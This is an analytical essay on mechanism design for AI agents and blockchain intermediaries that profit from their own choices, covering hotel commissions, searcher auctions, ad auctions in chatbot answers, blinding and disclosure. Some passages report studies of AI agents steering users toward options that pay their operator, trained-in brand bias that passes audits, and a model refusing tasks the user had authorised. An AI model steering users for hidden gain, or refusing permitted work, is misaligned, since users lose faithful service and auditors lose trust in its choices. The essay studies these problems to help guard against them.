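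To remove this temptation, the coordinator attaches a bet to each report. Users who report $40 win $24 if the commission is high and lose $36 if it is low. If a user's true *d* is $40, the commission is high 60% of the time, so the bet is fair. If the true *d* is $10, the commission is high only 40% of the time, so a user who reports $40 loses $12 on the bet on average, which cancels the gain from lying. Users who report $10 make the opposite bet. Matching bets keep the operator honest about *s*, and the coordinator no longer needs a subsidy.

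The stakes rise quickly as the correlation weakens. If *d* and *s* match in only 51% of requests, users have to win about $360 or lose about $375 on a single hotel booking. Zhang points out that payments grow without limit as information becomes less precise, and that *limited liability*, a cap on what a party can lose, rules out such payments. Few travellers would agree to owe $375 because a hotel's commission turned out to be low. The designer also has to know the probabilities exactly, since a small error would make honest users lose on average from bets that were meant to be fair.

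Correlation doesn't help get around the theorems of Bahrani and colleagues. The theorems require each user to have a best bid whatever the side-value is, so the probabilities of the side-values make no difference. A side bet on the commission would also need an honest report of the commission, and the intermediary in their model makes no report.

### Repeated requests

A traveller may use the same agent for years. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (Lamba, 2022) examines when a buyer and a seller who deal repeatedly can trade efficiently without outside money, even though either can leave at any time. One of Lamba's solutions combines a fee with the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, and it is simple to calculate for the two hotels.

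Suppose *d* and *s* take new values for each request, uniform between $0 and $60. Before each request, the user and the operator each pay a coordinator $5. The coordinator then applies the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which run an average deficit of $10, so the fees cover it on average. A user whose *d* is $60 today can expect nothing from today's request and still has to pay $5. But each later request is worth an average of $10 to the user, or $5 after the fee. The user therefore stays if they expect at least one more request on average, which requires each request to have at least a 50% chance of leading to another. Otherwise they quit.

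A subscription resembles this fee. It lets the parties trade a bad deal today against better ones later, which a single request cannot do.

The calculation depends on tastes changing between requests. Lamba shows that repetition stops helping if values persist strongly between periods, because with constant values the best contract repeats the best one-time contract. A traveller who always wants to be near the office has much the same *d* on every trip. If the traveller claims a high *d* today, that claim affects the terms of every later booking, so the temptation to exaggerate grows with the number of requests.

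As Lamba recounts, Athey and Segal constructed payments that produce efficient outcomes and balance in every period, but their mechanism does not let parties leave partway through. When they allow parties to leave, they obtain efficiency only if the parties are sufficiently patient. Yoon proved that patience is enough for efficiency if values never become permanently fixed and an outside party is willing to cover temporary deficits.

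Such an outside party also helps when one side can find out the other's current value, as the operator of an AI agent might by reading its users' messages. Honesty must then be the best choice even for someone who knows what the other party will report. Lamba finds that a third party that advances money in some periods and recovers it in others can still support efficient trade under this requirement whenever the usual conditions allow it. Efficient trade under this requirement is impossible if payments must balance within each period.

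Repetition also gives an operator a reputation to lose. Suppose steering a user to hotel B earns the operator $30 once, and honest service earns a $5 fee per booking. If the user has a 10% chance of noticing and would then leave for good, steering pays unless the operator expects more than $300 in future fees from that user, which is 60 bookings. The chance of noticing may be lower than 10%, since most participants in the e-book experiments failed to notice that a chatbot was steering them.

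In the model of Bahrani and colleagues, an operator's side-value can come from any source, including its interest in keeping a customer, so their theorems still hold. But the theorems concern mechanisms that must work for every possible side-value. A particular operator may earn so much from loyal customers that it prefers the same choice as the user.

### Changeable prices and complicated requests

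AI companies, unlike block producers, set their own payment rules. OpenAI launched a shopping feature called Instant Checkout in autumn 2025 and soon moved away from it, according to Inquisitr. OpenAI has also changed its ad auction within the auction's first year.

The freedom to change payments makes the impossibility harder to escape. If an operator would follow a mechanism even when it could change the payments, it would also follow that mechanism when it could choose only the outcome. Bahrani and colleagues have ruled out useful mechanisms of the latter kind. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't depend on who sets the rules, as long as users can refuse.

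For purchases, a payment system can supply some of the missing rigidity. Constantin describes how ChatGPT Wallet shows the user the items, the total and the card before each purchase, and the user approves with a face or fingerprint scan. This creates a record of what the user allowed, so the agent cannot quietly charge more, although it can still leave a better hotel off the list of options it gives the user.

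OpenAI expects users to drop these approvals over time and set limits on spending, categories or periods instead. A spending limit works like a bid in a first-price auction if the agent gains from higher prices. Suppose an operator earns 15% of the room price, and a user who would be content with a $150 room sets a limit of $200. Booking a $199 room instead earns the operator $7.35 more. Users who suspect the agent of favoring expensive rooms would set limits below their true maximum, and would sometimes miss a room they wanted.

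The remaining assumption is that each user reports a single number. But people tell AI agents what they want in sentences, and a request may have many possible answers, each with a different value to the user. Bahrani and colleagues note that their narrow assumptions make the impossibility stronger. A mechanism that could handle every kind of request would also have to handle the simple ones, which they proved is impossible.

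Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not extend as automatically, because it concerns particular distributions of values, and Figueroa and Skreta found cases with two assets where efficient agreement is possible. But adding hotels to the example doesn't reduce the subsidy. If there is a third hotel, with its own independent loss and commission, both uniform between $0 and $60, the average gain from choosing efficiently rises from $10 to $17. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments again give each party this whole gain, and a user who would lose $60 at either alternative would refuse to pay any fee, so the subsidy also rises to $17.

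Complicated requests are a bigger problem for the possible solutions. A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism needs the user's value for every option, and no user can list a value for every hotel in a city. According to Shahidi and colleagues, an agent may get a user's preferences wrong because people cannot fully or consistently state what they want, or because the agent misinterprets what they do state. They compare selling a house, where the seller mainly weighs price against speed, with buying one, where dozens of features matter. Small errors can add up across that many features. A fixed payment for accepting one alternative requires the user to compare only two options.

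### Three services

In a free ChatGPT conversation about hotels, ads may appear below the reply. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply, because OpenAI doesn't offer users a deal in which it pays them to accept a different answer. The welfare theorem of Bahrani and colleagues applies if some replies earn more advertising revenue than others and OpenAI lets the difference affect which reply it gives. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* promises that answers remain independent of ads. If the company keeps this promise, it chooses replies as a passive intermediary would.

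ChatGPT Wallet is initially available only to Pro subscribers in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). These subscribers pay a flat fee and see no ads, and OpenAI takes no cut of purchases made through it. Unless OpenAI gains from the agent's choice in some other way, such as through data, neither theorem prevents the agent from choosing what is best for the user.

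That would change if OpenAI started taking a percentage. At 5%, a $200 purchase would earn it $2.50 more than a $150 one. If the rate were public and the same for every merchant, users could calculate this difference from the prices. The side-value would then be neither private nor unlimited, but it would still favour the more expensive product. The agent can also miss the best option for reasons unrelated to side-value. Constantin reports that United Airlines has announced it will block agents from booking tickets, and that Amazon does not let them buy on its site.

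In *a booking through a travel agency's own agent*, such as Booking.com's Lola, the agency makes the recommendation and travellers usually don't know its commissions, so the theorems of Bahrani and colleagues apply directly. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem becomes relevant if the agency offers a discount or credit for choosing a hotel that pays it more. Such an offer cannot make every choice efficient unless the agency knows the traveller well or expects them to return often. It could still leave both the agency and the traveller much better off, like the $30 credit in the hotel example.

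## Can competition for requests bring the side-value into the open?

The payments in an active intermediary's mechanism cannot depend on the intermediary's side-value, because nobody reports it. In the 2024 version of their paper, Bahrani and colleagues get around this by having outside firms hold the side-value instead. These firms look for profitable opportunities in users' requests and bid for them, and the intermediary only collects the bids. The highest bid is a rough measure of the side-value, and the mechanism can use it to set users' fees.

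On blockchains, these firms are known as *searchers*. When a user's purchase of ether is about to move a price, a searcher can combine it with its own trade that profits from the change. It submits the two as a *bundle*, with a bid for inclusion. The party that publishes the block, the *proposer*, can then run standard software and take the best bids. Before searchers had a separate auction, several of them often competed for the same opportunity within one block. The first one captured it, and the others' transactions failed but still incurred fees and took up space in the block.

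### A fee that a searcher can pay

Bahrani and colleagues' *s-tipless mechanism* is modelled on this practice. It sets a base fee proportional to size and holds a first-price auction among searchers for each request. If the highest bid covers the base fee for the bundle, the searcher pays its bid and the user pays nothing. Otherwise, the user can pay the base fee for the request alone. The protocol burns the base fees, and the proposer keeps the rest of the searcher's bid.

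Suppose the base fee is $2 for a request alone and $3 for a bundle, which takes up more space.

| Best searcher bid | User's bid | What the block includes | User pays | Searcher pays | Burned | Proposer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1 | Bundle | $0 | $5 | $3 | $2 |
| $5 | $4 | Bundle | $0 | $5 | $3 | $2 |
| $2.50 | $4 | Request alone | $2 | $0 | $2 | $0 |
| $2.50 | $1 | Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

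Users had a reason to bid too little when the intermediary was active, because its side-value might make up the difference. Here, a searcher's $5 bid covers the fee whether the user bids $1 or $4, so the user gains nothing by bidding less. If no searcher covers the fee, the user faces a fixed price and can bid what the request is worth. The mechanism is therefore dominant-strategy truthful for users.

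It is also intermediary-compatible. The proposer earns money only from searchers' bids above the base fee, so it wants the highest bids and neither gains nor loses from requests without a searcher. It could profit from fake bids in a second-price auction, but not here, because each searcher pays its own bid. The disadvantage of the first-price auction is that searchers have to guess what their rivals will bid.

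In the last row, the user and the searcher together offer $3.50 for a bundle with a base fee of $3, but the mechanism rejects the bundle because neither offer is high enough alone. More generally, Bahrani and colleagues note that a mechanism with a minimum price cannot guarantee any fraction of the maximum welfare, since the only interested participant might value the request at slightly less than that price.

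### Fake bidders

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments with Clarke's rule would take both offers into account and charge each participant for the harm they do to others. If the protocol burned all the payments, the proposer would have no reason to interfere, but anyone on a blockchain can bid under several names.

Suppose a block has room for one request, and the best rival request is worth $10 to its user and searcher combined. The winning user pays $10 minus their searcher's bid, and the searcher pays $10 minus the user's bid, but neither payment can be negative. A user whose request is worth only $1 can bid $100 and also pose as a searcher who bids $100. Each bid alone exceeds $10, so both payments are zero. The user gains $1, and the block leaves out the request worth $10. With high enough bids, the same trick would work against a request worth $10,000, so the loss has no limit.

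Dominant-strategy truthfulness doesn't rule this out, because it only compares bids a participant could make under one name. Bahrani and colleagues therefore also require a mechanism to be *sybil-proof*, meaning nobody can gain by submitting extra bids under false identities.

### The SAKA mechanism

Their *searcher-augmented knapsack auction*, or SAKA, meets all these conditions. It ranks users and searchers by their bids per unit of size, and never adds a user's bid to a searcher's. It then lowers a threshold price until admitting anything more would overfill the block. Three rules determine the money:

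- A user whose request enters without a searcher pays the threshold price times the request's size.
- If a bundle enters, its user pays nothing. The searcher pays the threshold price times the bundle's size, or the second-highest searcher bid for the same request if that is higher.
- The protocol burns all payments.

In the next example, the block has room for two requests, and all requests and bundles are the same size.

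| Request | User's bid | Searchers' bids | Admitted | User pays | Searcher pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's | $6 | None | Yes | $3 | – |
| Ben's | $1 | $8 and $5 | Yes | $0 | $5 |
| Cara's | $3 | $2 | No | – | – |

The threshold is $3, because Cara's request would qualify at any lower price and the block has no room for it. Neither Ann nor Ben's searcher can pay less by changing their bid, unless they bid so little that they lose. Fake bids can only raise the threshold or the second-highest bid. The proposer earns nothing from any block, so it has no reason to cheat.

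SAKA guarantees at least (1 − γ)/2 of the maximum welfare, where γ is the largest share of the block that one request or bundle can take up. Bahrani and colleagues say γ is typically 2% or less, so the guarantee is typically at least 49%.

The proof adds up two losses. The first is unused space. If the next item in the ranking doesn't fit, the remaining space is smaller than that item, so at least 1 − γ of the block is full. The second comes from the ranking. A request worth *v* to its user and *w* to its searcher should count as *v* + *w*, but SAKA admits it only if one of the two bids is high enough. The larger of *v* and *w* is at least half their sum, so if SAKA leaves a request out, whatever takes its place has at least half as much value per unit of size.

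### Why truthful mechanisms cannot guarantee more than half

Bahrani and colleagues also prove that no deterministic mechanism can guarantee more than half of the maximum welfare if it is sybil-proof and dominant-strategy truthful for users and searchers. This holds even if each request takes up a negligible part of the block.

A bundle cannot enter without the user's request, so the mechanism has to split one price between two participants who may be the same person. Suppose it admits any pair whose bids total at least $10. In a truthful mechanism, each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. If the user and the searcher each bid $6, each pays $4. If each bids $10, neither pays anything, which is how the fake searcher got in for free. Bahrani and colleagues show that a mechanism can prevent this only by admitting pairs according to the larger of the two values instead of the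 sum.

Suppose some requests are worth $5 to the user and $5 to a searcher, while others are worth $5.01 to the user and nothing to any searcher. If requests are ranked by the larger of these two values, the second kind fills the block, and each place produces $5.01 of value instead of $10. Making the requests smaller doesn't help, because a block can hold any number of them.

The limit does not cover mechanisms that use chance or that are truthful only on average. *On Sybil-proof Mechanisms* (2024), which studies how to allocate a single good, similarly finds that more designs become possible if fake bids only have to be unprofitable on average.

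### What rebates have paid

Some Ethereum services waive the fee and also pass part of the searcher's bid on to the user. In these *order-flow auctions*, users send their transactions to a private service, which lets searchers bid for the right to trade immediately afterwards. One such service, MEV Blocker, gives users 90% of the winning bid and the rest to the parties that build and validate blocks, according to CoW DAO, which helped create it.

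Vinyas and Janicot (2025), in *Private MEV Protection RPCs*, sent 273 transactions through each of four such services between December 2024 and January 2025. Searchers' trades captured an average of 0.0035 ether through MEV Blocker, 0.0017 through Blink, 0.0011 through Merkle and 0.0009 through Flashbots Protect. MEV Blocker and Flashbots Protect passed this money on to the user, but Blink and Merkle kept it, as they do unless the sender has registered for an access key.

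Vinyas and Janicot work for CoW DAO, and their closing summary gives different average rebates for Merkle and Flashbots than the paper gives earlier, so the ranking deserves some caution. But the comparison shows that an auction for the side-value need not benefit the user. MEV Blocker's users also got exchange rates that were on average 0.21% better than through Flashbots, a difference that the rebates don't include and that was significant only at the 10% level.

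*SMG Acquires MEV Blocker* (SMG, 2026) reports that MEV Blocker has returned 6,177 ether to more than 4.5 million users since its launch in 2023. That is a total of about 0.0014 ether per user, less than half the average rebate for a single swap in the test. SMG belongs to Consensys, which makes the MetaMask wallet.

Harmful extraction continues alongside these auctions. Mizrach and Yoshida (2025), in *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering*, count more than one sandwich attack for every two blocks. They estimate that traders would pay a total of $7.2 million a month for a guaranteed place in the first quarter of the block.

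### Letting hotels bid for a guest

The s-tipless mechanism carries over most easily to AI agents if the sponsor doesn't affect what the user receives. For the earlier task that costs the operator $1, the operator could set a fee of $1 and let advertisers bid for a space beside the result. If the best bid is at least $1, the user pays nothing. This does as well as the free service in that example, and any user who valued the task at more than $1 could also pay for it without guessing what advertisers would bid.

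In Bahrani and colleagues' model, a request is worth the same to the user whichever bundle includes it, but a hotel's bid affects which hotel the user gets. If B bids $30 and the mechanism books it and waives the $5 fee, the user ends up with $40 instead of the $55 from A. The highest bid may come from the sponsor whose offer is worst for the user, such as a payday lender bidding for someone in financial trouble. MEV Blocker limits this danger by selling only the right to trade after the user.

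An AI agent could instead show the user every hotel's offer and let the user choose. If B offers $30 and all of it goes to the user, B is worth $65 to the user after the fee and A is worth $55. The user picks B exactly when the rebate exceeds their loss *d*, without having to report *d*. The operator earns $5 either way, so it is passive.

If the operator keeps 10% of the bid, as block builders and validators do at MEV Blocker, it earns $3 more when the user picks B. Its incentive to steer the user is a tenth of what it would be with the full commission, and a flat fee for each booking would remove the rest.

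Open bids do not avoid Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. The private side-value now belongs to the hotel instead of the agent. If no other hotel makes an offer, B does best to offer half of its gain, like the operator that made the user a single offer. Some users then stay at A even though B would be efficient. But if hotel C is just as good for the user as B and each gains $30 from a booking, B and C have to outbid each other, and the rebate rises towards $30.

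Bidders also have to know something about the request. A hotel that learns about a guest's early meeting nearby might raise its price instead of offering a rebate. Order-flow auctions have the same problem, because a searcher could use what it sees to trade against the user. Flashbots lets users decide how much searchers see. MEV Blocker mixes in fake transactions, so a searcher that tries to exploit a transaction may be acting on a fake one. An AI agent could give hotels the dates and the district but not the reason for the trip.

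### Auctions for advertisements in AI answers

Researchers have proposed many auctions for advertising in language model output. In most of them, advertisers bid, the platform keeps the revenue, and users neither bid nor receive a rebate. In this literature, a truthful auction is one in which advertisers do best by bidding honestly.

*Truthful by Omission* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) considers an answer with several places for ads, whose readers stop at the first ad they click. An early ad takes clicks from later ones, so a higher bid can change the whole arrangement and leave the bidder with fewer clicks, which gives advertisers a reason to misreport. The paper's solution is to leave out ads at random, and early ones more often. Suppose there are two ads, and a reader who sees either one clicks it half the time. The platform shows the first with probability 1/2 and the second with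 probability 2/3. The first then gets a click in 1/4 of cases. The reader reaches the second place in the other 3/4, so the second ad gets a click with probability 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4.

This makes honest bidding optimal on average and guarantees at least half of the maximum welfare. Unlike in SAKA, the factor of one half comes from keeping the answer's passages in a fixed order, and no method that keeps the order can guarantee more in general. In simulations with several ads, the mechanism achieved between 89% and 96% of the maximum on average. Welfare here means only what clicks are worth to advertisers, and Liu and colleagues treat the quality of the answer separately.

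Other designs let bids shape the text itself. In *Token-Level Advertising* (2026), an advertiser pays when the next piece of text improves its prospects and is paid when the text worsens them. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) lets a higher bid buy more candidate answers and sets prices from an estimate of how likely users are to engage with the ad. Both prove a form of truthfulness for advertisers. *LLM-Auction* (2025) trains the model to balance advertisers' value against user experience and charges winners their own bids, so some advertisers do best by bidding below their value.

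The designs also differ in whether they can decline to show ads. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) places a predetermined number of ads in every answer. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (Han and Dai, 2026) admits an ad only if it adds more than it takes away from the ad-free material. The minimum bid is the value of that material divided by the ad's relevance. If the material is valued at 20 cents, an advertiser must bid at least 40 cents for an ad with a relevance of 0.5 and at least $2 for one with a relevance of 0.1. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026), which sells influence over selected neurons of the model, also includes a measure of user utility in its objective.

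Han and Dai's minimum bids come closest to weighing user value against side-value. But the designer supplies the formula for valuing the ad-free material, and the user never reports anything. If the formula undervalues a good answer, irrelevant ads appear and the platform profits from the mistake.

These auctions also price only the side-value that passes through them. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that existing mechanisms mainly allocate space in the output, but commercial influence can enter through advice, the choice of tools or how an agent presents options. A travel agent that auctions a labelled space below its answer can still collect a hidden commission for the hotel it recommends above it.

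### Too few bidders

A bid is a good estimate of the side-value only if the bidder fears losing. Suppose several sponsors each value a request at an amount drawn uniformly between $0 and $60. In the equilibrium of a first-price auction with two sponsors, each bids half its value, and the winning bid averages $20. With five sponsors, each bids four fifths of its value, and the average rises to $40. A sponsor that knows it has no rivals will bid only the minimum, so its bid is almost useless for estimating what the request is worth to it.

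Competition on Ethereum is often weak. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (Sarenche and Liu, 2026) cites a study in which eleven searchers accounted for over 80% of the identified trading volume in arbitrage between centralised and decentralised exchanges, and the two largest accounted for 49.2%. It also cites work showing that validators receive most of the value when many searchers find the same opportunity, while searchers keep more when few do.

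Sarenche and Liu propose paying several searchers according to how much each adds to the value, instead of paying only the winner. This could keep smaller firms in the market, but it also rewards a searcher for submitting copies of its own bid under other names. So they reduce the payments when many bids arrive and burn the remainder. With suitable settings, copying is unprofitable on average.

### Intermediaries that pick sides

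The proposer in Bahrani and colleagues' model has no side-value of its own. In practice, most proposers on Ethereum buy finished blocks from specialised *builders*, and some builders have exclusive deals with searchers. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines transactions from September 2023 to August 2025 and identifies 75 streams of transactions that went mostly to particular builders. These streams brought in 71% of builders' trading-related revenue. No builder had more than 20% of the market in late 2022, but by September 2024 two builders together had 87.7%.

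Exclusive deals helped the leading builders grow, but Zhang and colleagues find that the builders' market share later stopped depending on income from those deals. They blame a market structure that gives large builders growing advantages and makes it hard for newcomers to enter. So auctioning the side-value can move the concentration to another part of the supply chain without removing it.

Such deals are a concern in theory because Bahrani and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, treat a group of colluding parties as one active block producer whose private value is the group's combined value. If an AI agent's operator owns one of the bidding hotels, or secretly shares its profits, the two likewise form a single active intermediary, and the original impossibility returns. An agent run by a store that competes with the other bidders is in this position from the start.

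*Boost+* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system meant to remove the incentive for exclusive deals. It runs the auction inside secure hardware that keeps the transactions confidential and lets outsiders check the program. If a searcher's transactions don't interact with anyone else's, the searcher does best to bid honestly and avoid exclusive deals, because it gets its entire bid back. This makes the value visible, but it also means that nobody else collects any of it. For searchers whose transactions do conflict, honest bidding is a dominant strategy only when the system's own block-building program beats the competing builders. In tests against programs from an existing builder, the system's program produced the best block 53.2% of the time.

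Another approach is to have several intermediaries compete. In *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for Leaderless Blockchain Protocols*, Garimidi, Heimbach and Roughgarden (2025) let several producers contribute to each block. Users pay their bids, and the producers that include a request split the payment equally. This guarantees at least 63.2% of the maximum expected welfare in equilibrium. But users have to guess what others will bid, and the paper proves that no mechanism of this kind can combine a useful welfare guarantee with a dominant strategy for users. The producers in the model are passive, so the paper doesn't show that competition would restrain agents with side-value.

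### Secret deals and invented bids

SAKA burns every payment so that the proposer is indifferent between blocks, but this also makes the proposer cheap to bribe. In the example with three users, Ben's searcher pays $5 only because of the rival bid for the same request. If an AI operator received the bids privately, it could ignore the rival bid in return for a $1 bribe. The searcher would then pay the $3 threshold plus the bribe, saving $1, and the operator would earn $1 instead of nothing.

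Burning also leaves a company without revenue from the auction. Blockchains can pay block producers a fixed reward for each block, and an AI service could similarly charge users a flat subscription. Without some such income, a commercial operator would have no reason to run SAKA.

Zhang, Park and Wu (2026), in *Beyond Incentive Compatibility*, study auctions run by a single block producer that cares only about money and can collude with a user. They show that no mechanism can let the producer earn revenue while making honesty best for each user, making honesty best for the producer, and ensuring that colluders cannot hurt others without also hurting themselves. Any three of these four conditions can be met together. All four can be met if the mechanism is randomized and a committee of at least three producers, fewer than half of them dishonest, runs the auction through a joint cryptographic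 computation. To copy this, an AI company would have to share control of its auction with outsiders.

False identities may be less of a problem for AI services than for blockchains. A platform can require a hotel to prove that it exists before it bids, and a traveller can't easily pass as a hotel. If these checks work, the mechanism doesn't have to be sybil-proof and the one-half limit no longer applies. The platform could then weigh user value and sponsors' bids together, using Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments.

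But if the operator keeps the revenue, the checks don't stop it from inventing bids in a second-price auction. Rebates give users a similar motive, because a user who receives 90% of the price gains if an accomplice bids it up. A first-price auction avoids both problems if bidders can't see each other's bids.

### Requests that nobody sponsors

A user without a sponsor either pays the base fee or is left out under the s-tipless mechanism, but under SAKA, other users' sponsors can also make that user worse off. Without searchers in the three-user example, the block would admit Ann and Cara for $1 each. Once searchers bid for Ben's request, Ben gets in for free, Ann pays $3, and Cara is left out. Total value rises from $9 to $15, but Ann and Cara each lose $2, while Ben gains $1 and the searcher gains $3. These gains and losses cancel out, so the entire $6 increase in value goes to burned payments.

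Many requests attract no bids. Vinyas and Janicot's test included 43 swaps between ether and a dollar-backed token, and none gave searchers an opportunity to profit, because that market is too large for one trade to move the price. When they compared MEV Blocker with Flashbots on 120 swaps, only 30 produced any value for searchers through either service.

Conversations with an AI assistant vary in the same way. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes an advertising system in Microsoft Copilot that allows ads only in the commercial parts of conversations where they seem unlikely to bother the user. In a 20-day experiment, the system increased the share of responses with ads by 74% and a standard measure of ad revenue by 22%. A request for help with a eulogy will probably never attract a sponsor, however much the answer matters to the user.

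An AI service can usually add computing capacity, so sponsored requests need not crowd out others as they do in a full block. But if the base fee only covers the cost, the operator profits only from sponsored requests and has little reason to improve its answers to unsponsored ones. Users without a sponsor do avoid the conflict of interest, because the agent gains nothing by steering them.

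## Can disclosure, blinding or a duty of loyalty remove the conflict?

Auctions reveal side-value by selling it. Other proposals change what the intermediary knows, what it may do, or whether it may keep a commission. Each removes a different assumption behind the impossibility theorems.

| Measure | Assumption it removes | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding | The party that chooses knows which option pays it | It cannot pick B when B is efficient |
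| Verified execution | The operator can depart from the rules | Both parties still have private values |
| Disclosure of the amount | Only the intermediary knows the side-value | The operator may understate it |
| Duty of loyalty or ban | The intermediary acts on side-value | The service may lose its income |
| Outside subsidy | Payments between the parties sum to zero | Someone has to provide the money |

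### Hiding the request or hiding the commission

Bahrani and colleagues suggest encryption as one way around their first theorem. In an *encrypted mempool*, users submit transactions that nobody can read until the block producer has fixed its block. If all transactions look the same, the producer cannot tell which ones would earn it a profit, so it behaves like a passive producer and a fixed price works again. But the producer may still learn about a transaction from other sources.

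*On the limits of encrypted mempools*, by Garimidi, Bonneau and Heimbach, lists several such sources. The size of an encrypted message, its arrival time, the sender's address and the fee can all suggest what it contains. Someone also has to hold the decryption key. If users held it, an attacker could place encrypted trades around a likely target and reveal only the profitable ones. Most designs therefore give the key to secure hardware or a committee, but committee members who secretly read transactions early leave no public evidence.

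*How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?* (Lin, Li and Lai, 2026) calculates how much information must leak before a sandwich attack is profitable on a common type of automated market maker. Suppose the market maker's pool holds $1 million of the token the user is paying with, the user accepts up to 1% less than the expected amount, and an attack costs $100. An attacker who knows only a range for the size of the trade can be sure of a profit if the bottom of that range is above about $9,900. If the trade is at least $12,000, for example, the attacker makes at least $21. The top of the range doesn't affect this guarantee, because the attacker's first trade must be small enough not to cancel the smallest possible order. If the bottom of the range is lower than that, an attack can still be profitable on average when large trades are likely.

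An AI agent has to read a request to book a hotel, whereas a block producer can include a transaction without reading it. So for AI agents, it makes more sense to hide the commission than the request. An operator can easily keep commission rates out of the model's instructions, but it still knows the rates, selects the search results and trains the next version of the model.

An independent clearing house could blind the operator too, by collecting the commissions and passing on only a monthly total. Suppose one of two hotels pays $30 and the operator has no idea which. It expects $15 from either and has no reason to override the user. But if it knows that large chains tend to pay, and so can guess correctly 60% of the time, it expects $18 from one hotel and $12 from the other, and again has a $6 incentive to steer. The operator could also learn from the monthly total which version of its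 model earns more, by running two versions in alternate months, and keep that one without learning which hotels pay.

Hiding the hotels' names would make guessing harder and could also remove a model's preference for certain brands. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) tested this in other fields. Hiding names changed 16% of a language model's top 20 predicted drug targets and 35% of its top 20 undervalued shares. When the names were visible, the model favoured famous entities over obscure ones with better data. It identified known drug targets equally well without the names. Hotels may be harder to disguise because their locations and photographs identify them.

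Blinding can also remove a defence against manipulation. *Reveal, Correct, Then Pay* (2026) points out that encryption hides transactions not only from attackers but also from traders who would correct a manipulated price. Similarly, an agent that doesn't know who paid for a favourable hotel description can't give it less weight. Users may also give up the protection for too little. Garimidi and colleagues expect some blockchain users to sell their keys for less than others can earn from their transactions, because they don't know how much that is. A traveller might likewise give up blinding for a few loyalty points.

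### Checking that the agent followed its rules

Secure hardware can also provide the commitment that an operator lacks. It runs a program in a sealed part of a chip and signs a statement identifying the program. The operator can then publish its rules and prove that the published version handled a request. If the hardware makes the booking, the operator no longer controls the choice and becomes an ordinary party with a private value. The theorems of Bahrani and colleagues then no longer apply, but Myerson and Satterthwaite's still does. With *d* and *s* uniform between $0 and $60, the parties can again gain up to $8.44 per request.

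This works best if the rule is simple. A rule such as "Book B only if the user has accepted $30" takes a few lines of ordinary code. A language model can interpret the user's request and leave the choice to that code. If the model itself chooses the hotel, outsiders can check less.

| Question | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Did the published model run with the published instructions? | The hardware's signed statement |
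| Does mentioning a commission change the choice? | Repeated runs with the commission moved or removed |
| Did the agent see every available hotel? | Only a comparison with records from the hotels |
| Did training favour hotels that pay? | Patterns over many requests, but not one choice |
| Why did the model choose B? | Its stated reasons, which may be wrong or incomplete |

To test whether a commission affects an agent's choices, an auditor could run each request twice, once with the commission at A and once at B. If the commission affects one choice in a hundred, 300 such pairs have a 95% chance of revealing it at least once. But a model that learned in training to favour certain chains would pass, because it would favour them wherever the commission was. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that companies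 may move advertising budgets from websites into AI development to gain such hidden influence. They argue that transparency solves only part of the problem and that outsiders need systems for measuring what agents do.

A model's explanation is a poor substitute for such measurement. In one trial in *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a model considered whether a company should end a research programme. The model's reasoning included the fact that the $75,000 saved would lift operating income above the target for the chief executive's $250,000 bonus. According to the paper, models can mention such a bonus openly and treat it as a business reason, without flagging a conflict of interest. Searching their reasoning for signs of concealment would therefore miss the problem.

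*Value Leakage* (2026) looks for admissions of bias. It asks a model for research papers relevant to a career choice between two companies, one of which made the model. It distinguishes replies that admit the model's connection to its maker influenced the selection of papers from replies that merely mention the connection, ignore it or deny any influence. "I may be biased" counts only as a mention, since it doesn't tell the user whether the selection is biased.

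Tests can also define loyalty through a contract and check the agent's observable actions against it. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* does this with 47 scenarios and cautions that the pass rates describe only those scenarios. In the evaluation, a model also failed in the opposite way by refusing tasks that the user had authorised, which avoids a conflict of interest but does not help the user.

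### Telling users about the commission

Disclosure can help a lot if it includes the size of the commission and users can act on it. Suppose the agent books A unless the user accepts B, and the rules give the user 90% of the disclosed commission for accepting. With *d* and *s* again uniform between $0 and $60, the average gain is $9.90 out of a possible $10, of which the user receives $8.10 and the operator $1.80. The usual limit of $8.44 doesn't apply because only *d* is still private. But the operator would gain by understating the commission, so somebody has to check the disclosed amount, for instance by asking the hotel.

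A "sponsored" label does much less. In this example, users already know that B pays something, and the label doesn't show the amount or give them a share of it. They can only respond by trusting the recommendation less.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that people generally discount a human adviser's biased advice too little, even after the adviser discloses the conflict. Disclosure can also make the advice worse, because advisers may feel that they have done their duty and can now exaggerate, or may exaggerate to offset the expected discount. The first motive presumably doesn't apply to software, but an operator could still respond to a mandatory label by making the agent more persuasive.

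Partial disclosure can move the problem elsewhere. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, sent trained customers to life insurance agents in India. In 60 pilot visits where term insurance was the right product, agents recommended it only 9% of the time. The alternatives paid agents more, but a customer who bought term insurance and saved the difference in premiums could get over six times as much value as from a whole-life policy.

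In July 2010, India's insurance regulator required agents to disclose their commissions on policies linked to the stock market. Agents then recommended these policies much less often and shifted to whole-life policies, whose commissions were higher and remained undisclosed. Similarly, if AI agents had to disclose hotel commissions but not payments for data, they could shift to recommending options that earn them data payments. Customers who told the insurance agents that they had already spoken to another agent received better advice. In the version of the study published in 2017, Anagol and colleagues also use a survey to examine how much the agents' limited knowledge contributed to the poor advice.

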